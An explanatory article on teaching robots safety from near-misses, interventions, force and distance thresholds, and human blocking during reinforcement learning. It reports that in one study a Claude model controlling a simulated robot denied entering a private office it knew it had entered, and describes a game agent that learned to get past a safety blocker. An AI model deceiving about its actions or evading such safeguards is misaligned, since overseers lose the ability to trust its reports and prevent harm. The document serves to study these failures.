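# Learning a robot's safety constraints from near-misses and human interventions

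## Why robots need to learn about danger before an accident

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour from data and experience, whereas older robots follow a program that an engineer wrote in full. Much of that experience comes from trial and error. An arm alone in a cage may drop a part or bend its gripper while it learns, but a robot that works beside people could injure someone, so its worst errors must not happen even once. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to teach robots what to avoid from *precursor events*, which could have led to harm but did not. Examples include a person seizing the controls or an arm halting just before it reaches someone's hand. Aviation has long collected reports of close calls for similar reasons.

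The problem grows with the number of robots and with how much each one moves. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. It also notes that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day.

### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical account of trial and error. At each moment, the robot and its surroundings are in some *state*, which includes where the joints are, what the gripper holds and where people stand. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the left. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that its designers have set to be high when the task goes well. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses the next action from what the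 robot senses. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the environment as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

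At the start the robot knows neither T nor R. A model-based learner builds an estimate of T and uses it to look ahead. A model-free learner skips that step and learns directly from how its actions turn out. In Q-learning, a common model-free method, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

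Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The robot gets the new information in the bracket, r and s′, only by taking action a in state s. Suppose that swinging the arm through the spot where a cook is standing would bring a reward of −1,000. Until the robot does this, the −1,000 does not enter the update, and the swing keeps its initial value. A neural network helps by spreading each correction to similar states and actions, but something still has to go wrong before there is a correction to spread.

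Saunders and colleagues start from the problem that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. They grant that model-based methods have some advantage here. That advantage probably shrinks when the data contain no accidents, because the model has had no examples of collisions to learn from.

A robot can make its mistakes in simulation, but this works badly for the cases that matter most. The simulator would have to reproduce how people change their behaviour in response to the robot, and for many tasks nobody can do that accurately. A robot can also start by copying a person. Saunders and colleagues expect a copied policy to be much safer than a random one. But any difference between the robot's behaviour and the person's can produce an unsafe action, and further reinforcement learning can introduce dangerous behaviour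 that the person never showed. Saunders and colleagues proposed having a person block dangerous actions while the robot learns.

### Learning from crashes

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) instead collected accidents deliberately in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, to teach a cheap hobby drone to fly indoors by camera. Human pilots do not fly into avoidable obstacles, so recordings of their flights contain no examples of what to avoid. The researchers put a protective hull on the drone and had it take off, fly straight in a random direction until it hit something, then return to its starting point and try another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying.

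The accelerometer marked the instant of each collision, so the images could be labelled without human help. Images from the start of a flight, far from the obstacle, became positive examples, meaning it was fine to keep going. Images from the last moments before impact became negative examples, and the researchers ignored the ones in between. A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart. In use, it classified the whole camera image and also the left and right parts separately. When the way ahead looked unsafe, the drone stopped and turned towards whichever side looked safer.

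The researchers tested the drone in six environments, two of which it had trained in, with five flights in each. In all six, it flew further before a collision than a rival system that steered by estimated depth. Around a glass door, which depth estimates handle badly, the drone averaged 27.9 metres and the rival 3.1. Human pilots who saw only the camera image did better than the drone in four of the environments, but it beat them in a hallway, both with and without chairs.

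So a robot can learn from accidents, given enough of them. The drone's researchers could accept so many crashes because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace, which made the cost of a crash, in their word, "negligible". A robot arm working near a person could injure them, and even a system that learned a thousand times faster than the drone would still need eleven or twelve collisions. Physical mistakes are a problem even when no one gets hurt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that real attempts use up time, equipment and often human effort for supervision and resets, and that a failure can leave the robot in a state where it cannot continue its original plan.

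The drone study's choice of negative examples does carry over, though. They were pictures taken shortly before impact, so the network learned to recognise the approach to a crash. The crash itself only marked which pictures those were. If another signal could mark them, such as a person pressing a stop button, a robot could in principle learn much the same lesson without the impact. An accelerometer spike proves that the drone hit something, so it is a more certain signal than a button press, which shows only that someone was worried.

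### Rules written in advance

A more familiar approach is to write the dangers down. Engineers can list in advance most of what a robot must not do on a factory floor because they control what stands where, but this is harder in homes. Saunders and colleagues say that hand-coding a program to recognise dangerous actions does not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives household examples.

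In one example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the arm obeys a rule to stay clear of the pitcher throughout, the cord can still drag the pitcher onto the floor. In other examples, the right motion depends on what an object holds or what it is made of. The robot should handle a full cup differently from an empty one near electronics, and metal differently from plastic near a microwave. The right motion can also depend on what happened earlier. A cloth that has just wiped up paint should not touch a pale chair, even if someone has folded it so that no paint shows.

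A robot that stops whenever it is in doubt can still cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. If the water were boiling and a person were close by, the quicker stop could well be more dangerous.

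Newer systems use an AI model to work out the rules for the scene in front of the robot, which extends what rules can cover. In experiments that Tsai and colleagues review, one such system restricted an arm's motion differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and prevented it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. But in 30 trials of another system on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the forbidden zone in the wrong place. The robot reliably enforced boundaries that were correct, so a faster or stricter enforcement program would not fix these errors.

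### Models that are safe in conversation

A robot may already have the knowledge it needs. General-purpose AI models now control some robots. These models were trained on a lot of text about knives, stoves and small children, and they give sensible advice about all three in conversation.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested whether AI models behave as well when controlling a robot as they do in text. They put Anthropic's five latest generally available Claude models through six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when responding to text descriptions of the scenarios, but did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected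 that it had.

The researchers warn that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results, including the knife figure, do not reflect real-world rates. Still, the drop from text to robot gives good reason to doubt that a model that answers well about a situation will also act well in it.

Models other than Claude also show this gap. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that sets the same tasks in text and in robot form, found large differences in unsafe-action rates between the two for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared models on five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and reports in its subtitle that refusal "does not survive robot control".

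The explanations differ, and the remedy depends on which is right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that the models often failed to understand their environment. *SayDo* found that models mostly notice the hazard and go ahead anyway. It tentatively suggests that safety training covers conversations far better than the loop of sensing and moving by which a model controls a robot. If that is right, modest amounts of safety data from robot tasks may help, as might a monitor that checks commands before the robot carries them out. If the problem is perception, the robot needs examples of what danger looks like through its own cameras. Both remedies require records of robots getting into dangerous situations, and accidents are an unacceptable way to collect them near people.

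### Precursor events

Precursor events can supply such records. They come in four kinds:

- A *near-miss* is a precursor event in which people escaped harm by a small margin or by chance.
- An *intervention* is any act by which a person overrides the robot. The person who watches the robot and can do this is the *overseer*. In a *block*, the overseer stops a proposed action before the robot carries it out. In a *takeover*, the overseer steers the robot for a while and then hands control back. An emergency stop is also an intervention.
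- An *aborted motion* is a movement that the robot's own safety system breaks off.
- An *exceedance* is a recorded moment at which a measured quantity, such as contact force or distance to a person, passes a set threshold.

A robot is carrying a pan of boiling water from the stove to the sink while a cook chops onions with her back to the robot. The boiling water is a *hazard*, something capable of causing harm, for the whole trip, even if nothing goes wrong. The cook steps back towards the fridge but happens to pause to wipe her hands, and the pan passes two centimetres behind her elbow. This is a *near-miss*, because if she had not paused, the water would have gone over her arm, and the burn would have been the *harm*.

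The same scene would have been an intervention if an overseer had seen the cook move and frozen the arm, or an aborted motion if a proximity sensor had halted it. If the robot logs every time it comes within 10 centimetres of a person, the pan behind the elbow is an exceedance as well as a near-miss. The categories overlap because an exceedance needs only a measurement and a threshold, while a near-miss involves a judgement about what almost happened.

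An invented example puts numbers on this. A kitchen robot works beside people for 200 hours and makes 12,000 arm motions, one a minute on average. Nobody gets hurt. The log for the period looks like this:

| Event | Kind | Count | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Intervention | 25 | 8 hours |
| Takeover | Intervention | 40 | 5 hours |
| Motion broken off by the safety system | Aborted motion | 90 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
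| Pass within 10 cm of a person | Exceedance | 300 | 40 minutes |
| Injury | Harm | 0 | – |

These 200 hours included no injuries, so a robot that could learn about danger only from injuries would have learned nothing from them. The other rows add up to 455 records, but they probably describe fewer than 455 separate occasions, since a close pass may have prompted the overseer to take over. Near-misses have no row of their own because someone would have to judge how close each occasion came to an injury. Some of the 300 close passes may have been dangerous, like the pan behind the cook's elbow, and others harmless, like the robot handing somebody a spoon.

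## Choosing which events count as warnings

The number of warnings in a robot's log depends on the thresholds people choose. If the kitchen robot counted every pass within a metre of a person instead of 10 centimetres, its 300 close passes might become 10,000, even though it moved the same way. The choice also affects what the robot learns, because its developers will use the logged moments as examples of danger and take examples of safety from the rest.

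Blocks and takeovers depend on an overseer's judgement. A robot can record contact force, distance to a person, time to collision and its own stops without an overseer, so these signals are easy to collect, but none of them captures every danger.

### Contact force and pressure

A force sensor in a robot's wrist measures how hard the arm presses on whatever it touches. A robot without one can estimate the force from the torque, or turning force, in its joints. Pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact, needs its own limit because a push that is harmless from a flat palm can break the skin when applied with the tip of a knife.

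The best-known limits on contact force and pressure come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share space with workers. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits largely to a University of Mainz project that measured the force and pressure at which pain began in 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults. Those tests used slow, sustained contact. The specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

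A force limit on its own helps only once the robot has touched someone, so the specification converts it into a speed limit. It treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to stand for soft tissue. If the robot arrives at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then ½μv² of the robot's energy has gone into the spring, where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring pushing with force F stores F²/2k. Setting F to the limit F_max and solving for v gives the fastest permissible approach:

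v_max = F_max / √(kμ)

For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a forearm, which the specification assumes to be 2 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 1.33 kilograms. If a worktop pins the forearm so that it cannot recoil, μ rises to the robot's full 4 kilograms, and the permissible speed for the same force limit drops by 42%. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed formula does not cover this clamped case. They also note that its force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre. A contact area twice as large would allow twice the speed, and a fork in the gripper would allow a lower speed.

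The current standard for installing industrial robots, ISO 10218-2, still includes these limits. Its 2025 edition incorporated most of the specification's requirements, and Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into Annex M unchanged. The contents list of the identical British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), marks Annex M as informative (guidance) and Annex L, on separation distance, as normative (binding). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) identifies a new requirement for installers to measure forces and pressures during contact. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as current but due for revision.

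The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Under that edition, only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife.

ISO (2025) does not cover a kitchen robot in a home because it excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and any place open to non-working adults. A developer can still use the contact limits, but they are based on measurements of healthy adults and are a poor guide to what would hurt a toddler.

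Force readings miss any harm that does not come from pressing. If the boiling water had gone over the cook's arm, the robot would have registered no contact force. The harms they catch also depend on which feature of the force engineers track. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes bounds on the size of a force, how fast it rises, and its impulse, which is the force added up over time. A limit on size alone cannot distinguish a slow lean from a sharp knock if both peak at the same value.

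### Distance to a person

Laser scanners and depth cameras can measure the gap between a robot and the nearest person. In industry, the threshold is the protective separation distance, the minimum gap that lets the robot stop before a person walking towards it can reach it.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.08 metres as it brakes. In this example, engineers add 0.15 metres to allow for measurement error and for a hand reaching out ahead of the body.

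| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot is at rest | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot, before it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| Robot, while braking | – | 0.08 m |
| Allowances | – | 0.15 m |
| Protective separation distance | – | 0.92 m |

A distance of 0.92 metres is easy to keep on a factory floor, but the aisle between two kitchen counters may be only 1.2 metres wide. Suppose the gripper is working at the front edge of one counter while the cook stands opposite, with her back against the other. If her body takes up 30 centimetres, the gap is 0.9 metres, so she is inside the threshold and has no room to step back. Someone chopping beside the robot at the same counter is even closer. Almost every motion the robot made while people were cooking would therefore be an exceedance. The log could hold close to 12,000 of them, with nothing to distinguish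 the one in which the pan passed behind the cook's elbow.

Lowering the threshold to 10 centimetres cuts the list to 300 but leaves the robot too little time to stop. At the speeds in the table, the person and the robot close a 10-centimetre gap in under 0.05 seconds, less than half the robot's reaction time. The log would also omit every dangerous approach that ended at 15 or 20 centimetres because the cook jumped aside, while still including every harmless handover of a spoon.

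Engineers can instead recalculate the distance continually from measured speeds. When the cook stands still, her 0.64 metres drop out of the sum, leaving 0.28. That works until she steps back without looking, which is the movement that made the pan dangerous. Engineers can choose the distance for logging more freely than the distance for stopping, because a late or unnecessary log entry does not hurt anyone or interrupt the cooking. The robot could stop at one distance and log at another. It could also store the smallest gap for every motion and let whoever analyses the data choose the threshold.

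### Time to collision

The time to collision, assuming that nobody changes course, is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A gripper 10 centimetres from a hand is 1 second from contact if it approaches at 0.1 metres per second, but only 0.05 seconds away at 2 metres per second, a difference that distance alone doesn't capture. A sensible threshold is the time the robot needs to stop, 0.4 seconds in the example above, plus a margin.

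The main weakness of time to collision is that it depends on an estimate of speed. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds between them, so a 5-centimetre error in one distance reading puts the speed off by 1.5 metres per second. Averaging over several pictures reduces the error but uses up time that the robot may need for braking. The measure also misses some risks because it assumes a steady course. Two people carrying hot pans side by side down an aisle have no closing speed, and so no time to collision, although one stumble would bring them together.

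Time to collision has an advantage in the case of the cook and the pan. It was short while she was stepping back and rose sharply when she paused. A log of short times to collision would therefore have recorded the danger just before her chance pause ended it.

### When a close pass is a false alarm

A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, could in principle judge from camera images whether a close pass is dangerous. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark built from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share rooms. In one task, a model is given three moments from an episode and must identify whether the robot is about to hit the person, something else, or nothing. The simulator supplies the correct answer.

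Some clips in the "neither" group are deliberately hard. The robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart, but no contact follows within about a second, so a good monitor should stay silent. Given ordinary colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 raised the alarm on 77% of these clips and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, did so on 34%. Differences of less than about 20 points are within the margin of error. A human expert with the same views raised false alarms on 47%. Adding two cameras lowered the expert's rate to 22% but hardly helped the models. Robotics-ER raised fewer false alarms than the other models, but it was not the better monitor because it still missed many real collisions.

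Much of the trouble came from misjudging distance. When the researchers repeated the test on real recordings of a robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 raised the alarm on 10 of 12 harmless close passes. Its answers nearly always followed from its own estimates of distance and movement, but its distance estimates correlated only weakly with motion-capture measurements, at 0.24 in one task and 0.44 in the other. The entries in a log built from such a model's alarms would mostly indicate only that people had been nearby.

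Wang and colleagues call these close passes near-misses because the robot came within 1.5 metres of a person, but only some would be true near-misses. A person 1.4 metres from a slow robot is in little danger. Labelling all the passes safe makes sense for testing an alarm, because people will soon turn off an alarm that sounds whenever someone is near. The same labels could cause harm when used to teach a robot what to avoid. The pan behind the cook's elbow touched nobody, so this rule would label that pass safe, and the robot would learn that it can carry boiling water that close to a person.

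### Protective stops and aborted motions

A protective stop happens when the safety system halts the robot in the middle of a motion. The controller can log it without an extra sensor. The threshold is whatever condition triggers the stop, such as reaching a force limit or a person crossing a laser beam. A faulty sensor can also trigger one. Of the kitchen robot's 90 aborted motions, perhaps 30 came from a hand in the way and 60 from a greasy lens, but nobody could tell them apart unless the cause of each stop was recorded.

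Aborted motions also provide no warning of hazards that the system aborting them can't detect. A system that detects people but not lamp cords will never stop for a cord. When the system does stop the arm, we can't know whether the arm would have hit a person's hand or the hand would have moved away in time.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for training robots with little human help, ends a training trial as soon as an arm breaks a safety limit and counts the trial as a failure. The robot station then resets itself for another attempt. Before training starts, AI coding agents build the limits for each task with human feedback. The limits restrict the arms' positions and movements but leave enough room to finish the task. The agents ran experiments on eight two-armed stations, on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties.

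Leaving the safe region counts as a failure, just as dropping the pin does, so training for success also discourages leaving, and no one has to label the events. But the success rate alone does not separate the two kinds of failure, so a developer who wants to study the boundary crossings has to record the reason for each failure. The limits also describe only the arm and not the people around it, whereas in a kitchen the safe region would have to change whenever the cook moved.

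The same system shows how a protective measure can hide a warning. Its grippers have a force cap, so a misaligned pin causes a harmless stall instead of a damaging push. This is useful on robots that run unattended, but it means bad contacts appear in the logs as stalls. A search for excessive gripping forces may therefore find nothing, however often the robot misjudges the hole.

### Collisions in successful runs

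*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) gives good reason to use these signals rather than judge a robot only by whether it completes its tasks. The paper examines six published AI agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, such as to go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table. A run counts as a success if the agent stops within 3 metres of its goal. In the usual simulator setting, an agent that walks into a wall slides along it and keeps going, and the collision doesn't affect its score.

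Depending on the agent, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision. When the researchers switched off sliding, so that walls stopped the agent, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. A common shortcut, used in some navigation programs, is to assume a collision only when the agent fails to move. With sliding on, that test detected no collision in 78% to 88% of the runs that had one.

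The researchers then tested which signals could predict a collision within the next three steps. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranked a random risky moment above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The policy's own outputs, such as how evenly it was split between its options, scored between 0.30 and 0.67. The free space ahead, calculated from depth images, scored 0.76 to 0.83. A record of where the agent had already got stuck scored 0.86 to 0.98.

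That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the agents often pushed against the same obstacle repeatedly, and a record of past stalls easily predicts the second push but cannot predict the first. A robot working beside a person needs to avoid the first contact. At places where an agent had not yet got stuck, depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85, while the policy's outputs scored 0.48 to 0.65. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the inner workings of a policy might contain better information than its outputs. Until someone extracts it, a log should be based on measurements of the surroundings rather than the policy's apparent confidence.

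This benchmark counts a collision when the simulator cuts a step short at the edge of the walkable area. It simulates no moving people or forces, so we can't infer anything about injuries from the percentages, but they do show how much contact a success rate can leave out.

### What to log

The navigation results also show that a log needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. With sliding turned off, one agent averaged 300 collision steps per run but fewer than four separate collisions, because it kept pushing against obstacles. For another agent, Pham and colleagues added a program that blocks risky forward steps. Collision steps fell from 21.1 to 3.0 per run, while separate collisions rose from 2.2 to 2.5. The program appears to reduce collisions only if a developer counts steps, so both measures are worth recording.

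For the pan behind the cook's elbow, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 18:42:07, by the sink |
| Threshold passed | Distance to a person below 10 cm |
| Closest value | 2 cm, pan to elbow |
| Time past the threshold | 0.4 s |
| Speeds | Pan 0.5 m/s; elbow 0 m/s, after 0.6 m/s half a second earlier |
| Load | Pan of boiling water |
| Source of the action | Learned policy, version 14 |
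| Response | None; the motion finished as planned |
| Recording | Cameras and joints, from 10 s before to 5 s after |

The closest value matters as much as the fact that the robot passed the threshold. An analyst can use it to recount events under a different threshold, and estimating accident rates from exceedances requires knowing how far each one went past the threshold. In the table, only the elbow's earlier speed indicates that the cook had been stepping back, and only the load indicates that a touch would have burned her. Recording the source of each action prevents a person's mistake during a takeover from being counted against the policy. Xiao and colleagues label every step with this source, and their software uses the label to store human and robot actions separately.

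The recording should start well before the event, because the robot needs to learn to recognise what leads up to it. Zhang and colleagues note that detailed data on failed and near-miss contacts are scarce, which is a reason to keep the full recording even when a short summary would be enough for the safety report. Developers also need recordings of ordinary motions, chosen at random, so that the robot can compare dangerous motions with safe ones.

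Finally, the log has to include exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Airlines that search flight data for exceedances need to know how many flights they searched, and robot developers need to know the number of hours and motions. The kitchen robot's 300 close passes in 200 hours and 12,000 motions come to 1.5 an hour, or 2.5 per hundred motions. If a software update doubles its pace, and it makes another 12,000 motions with 200 close passes over the next 100 hours, the hourly rate rises to 2 while the rate per hundred motions falls to 1.7. Each motion is then less likely to bring the robot close to someone, but a cook working beside it has more close passes per hour. The log should also record when people were present, because if they were in the kitchen for only half of the first 200 hours, the original rate was 3 per hour of shared work.

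## Having a person block dangerous actions while the robot learns

A near-miss log records a danger only after it has occurred, such as when a robot has already carried a pan of boiling water past a cook's elbow. If an overseer blocks the movement before it starts, the robot gets a labelled example of danger without anyone coming close to a burn. Saunders and colleagues turned this idea into a training scheme in 2017 and tried it on Atari video games, where accidents hurt no one. The scheme prevented all simple accidents. For anything harder, they estimated that a person would have to watch for months or years, and much of the later research tries to reduce that time.

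### How blocking works

Saunders and colleagues reserve the word *catastrophic* for actions that the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. A car that is learning to drive may dawdle, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer judges each case on sight, so nobody has to write a definition of danger in advance. Each step of training goes as follows:

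1. The agent, which is the program that is learning, observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The overseer looks at both before anything moves. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead and the agent receives the usual reward.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* in its place, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward.
4. The computer stores s and a with a label, "blocked" or "allowed".

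In the earlier Q-learning example, the −1,000 would then enter the update without the arm ever making the swing.

The stored labels then train a blocker, here a neural network that gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1. The program blocks every action that scores above a threshold. Missing a dangerous action could injure someone, while blocking a safe one only slows learning, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task. With a threshold of 0.01, a blocker might stop a dangerous swing that scores 0.4 but also a harmless reach for a spoon that scores 0.03. Raising the threshold to 0.05 allows the reach and still stops the swing.

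Once the blocker does well on examples kept out of its training, the overseer leaves and the blocker takes over permanently. However, a few dozen such examples cannot rule out a miss rate of one in a hundred. The blocker also needs a substitute for each action it blocks. The researchers used simple rules, such as always moving the paddle up in Pong. A robot needs a more careful substitute, since a sudden stop can spill what it is carrying.

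### Three Atari games

Two of the researchers acted as overseers and watched each new agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react. The blocker then ran for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose which game events to treat as catastrophes.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with blocking |
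|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow the learning, and the agents in Pong and Space Invaders still played well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths fiftyfold, but the agent still died about 100 times in every million frames.

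In Pong, the researchers also attached the same blocker to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter it. A developer could therefore label data once and reuse the blocker on later versions of a policy, at least when the danger is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

### Why penalties alone did not work

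An agent may still need blocking even after it has learned from large penalties for dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues tested this by letting catastrophes go ahead after the human phase while still penalising them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by playing on. Catastrophes became much rarer, but the agents kept causing them at a low rate in all three games.

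The cause in Pong was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent learns to avoid the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains fewer and fewer penalties for going there, so further training can overwrite what it learned.

To check this, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong still proposed a catastrophic action. An ordinary agent, which kept learning and chose its actions partly at random, did so about 1.2 times per 100 games. When it always chose its top-rated action instead, the rate rose to 7.9. Switching off learning cut the rate to 0.3, and switching off both learning and randomness cut it to zero. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot that has behaved well for weeks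 could become dangerous again through further training, which is why this scheme never removes the blocker.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and loses a life if it catches him. Agents often learn that dying at the right moment sends them back to replay part of Level 1, where they score more than they would on the harder Level 2. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

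The blocker had probably failed because a figure at the top of the screen looked unlike its training examples. The agent could find such mistakes without knowing anything about the blocker. It tried many things at random, and training reinforced whatever scored well, so it was likely to eventually find any mistake that raised its score. The same could happen with a robot that gets more reward for working faster. If the blocker fails to recognise an unusual shortcut close behind a person, training will favour that route.

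The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Labels matter this much partly because dangerous examples are scarce. The Pong data contained only 120 of them, so mislabeling ten would have removed a twelfth of the blocker's examples of danger.

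### Dangers that a last-moment block can prevent

All three catastrophes were what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that a different action just beforehand would prevent them. The Pong paddle, for example, can always move up before it enters the forbidden zone. An overseer therefore needs no skill at the game to prevent these catastrophes. Preventing a lost point in Pong would require playing well, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, leaving no last-moment move that can reach the ball.

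Both kinds of danger occur in a kitchen. An arm moving slowly towards a hand can stop in time. But if the robot has lifted a heavy pot of boiling water with a poor grip, it may be unable to save the pot once it begins to slip, so the overseer would have had to block the grip. Speed can turn a danger that can be stopped in time into one that can't. The robot in the earlier distance example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, and a person needs time to notice the danger and press a button. The overseer can't prevent a danger that develops in less time than these two delays combined. The researchers could slow down their computer game. A developer can also slow down the robot, but not the cook stepping back near it.

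### The cost in hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person takes over each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

That was a favourable case, because a new Pong agent blunders constantly. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour shifts. Examples of bad behaviour take longer to collect when the robot behaves well from the start. Saunders and colleagues estimate that oversight would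 take a year or more for a game in which an agent needs 100 million frames just to reach all the places where it might fall.

Another estimate comes from the kitchen robot's log, which has 25 blocks in 12,000 motions, so ρ is 480. The robot makes one motion a minute, and an overseer cannot judge motions faster than the robot proposes them, so t is 60 seconds. Collecting 120 blocks would therefore take 960 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work. A kitchen also has many more kinds of danger than Pong, so 120 examples would probably be far too few.

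A developer can reduce ρ by starting the robot close to danger. In Space Invaders, the agent reacted to its first blocks by staying on the far left of the screen, where it could not shoot the other barriers. The researchers estimated that labelling shots at those barriers would take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some games in the middle or on the right. Starting close to danger does not change the number of dangerous proposals that the overseer has to catch. An overseer who misses one dangerous proposal in 500 has about a one-in-five chance of missing at least one out of 120, and a single miss with a real robot could injure someone.

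Starting with human demonstrations saves labour in teaching the task. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), people first demonstrated how to land a simulated drone, then took over when it went wrong. This combination needed on average 32% less data than demonstrations alone to reach the same performance. But a robot that starts out competent has a high ρ, so demonstrations do little to cut the hours spent waiting for rare dangers.

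### Looking ahead before acting

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined a model-based learner's predictions with blocking. Their agents moved through two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. For the first 50 attempts, an agent moved at random to gather data for a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward. For the next 150, it planned each step by generating random sequences of actions, using the model to predict the reward from each, and taking the first action of the best one. A person blocked dangerous actions for at most 1,000 steps before a blocker took over. A model-free policy then trained on the successful attempts before making another 1,000 attempts.

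The agent entered the fire 7 times in training, compared with 54 times for a model-free agent with a blocker. In the water world, the figures were 22 and 157. Much of the gain came from planning, since even without a blocker the planning agent entered the fire 49 times and the model-free agent 162 times. In Prakash and colleagues' results for four amounts of training data, their blocker's recall (the share of dangerous actions it caught) averaged 98%, compared with 98.5% for the blocker trained on model-free data. They nonetheless say theirs had higher average recall. Their blocker raised fewer false alarms. After 1,000 labelled steps, 81% of its blocks were correct, compared with 70% for the other.

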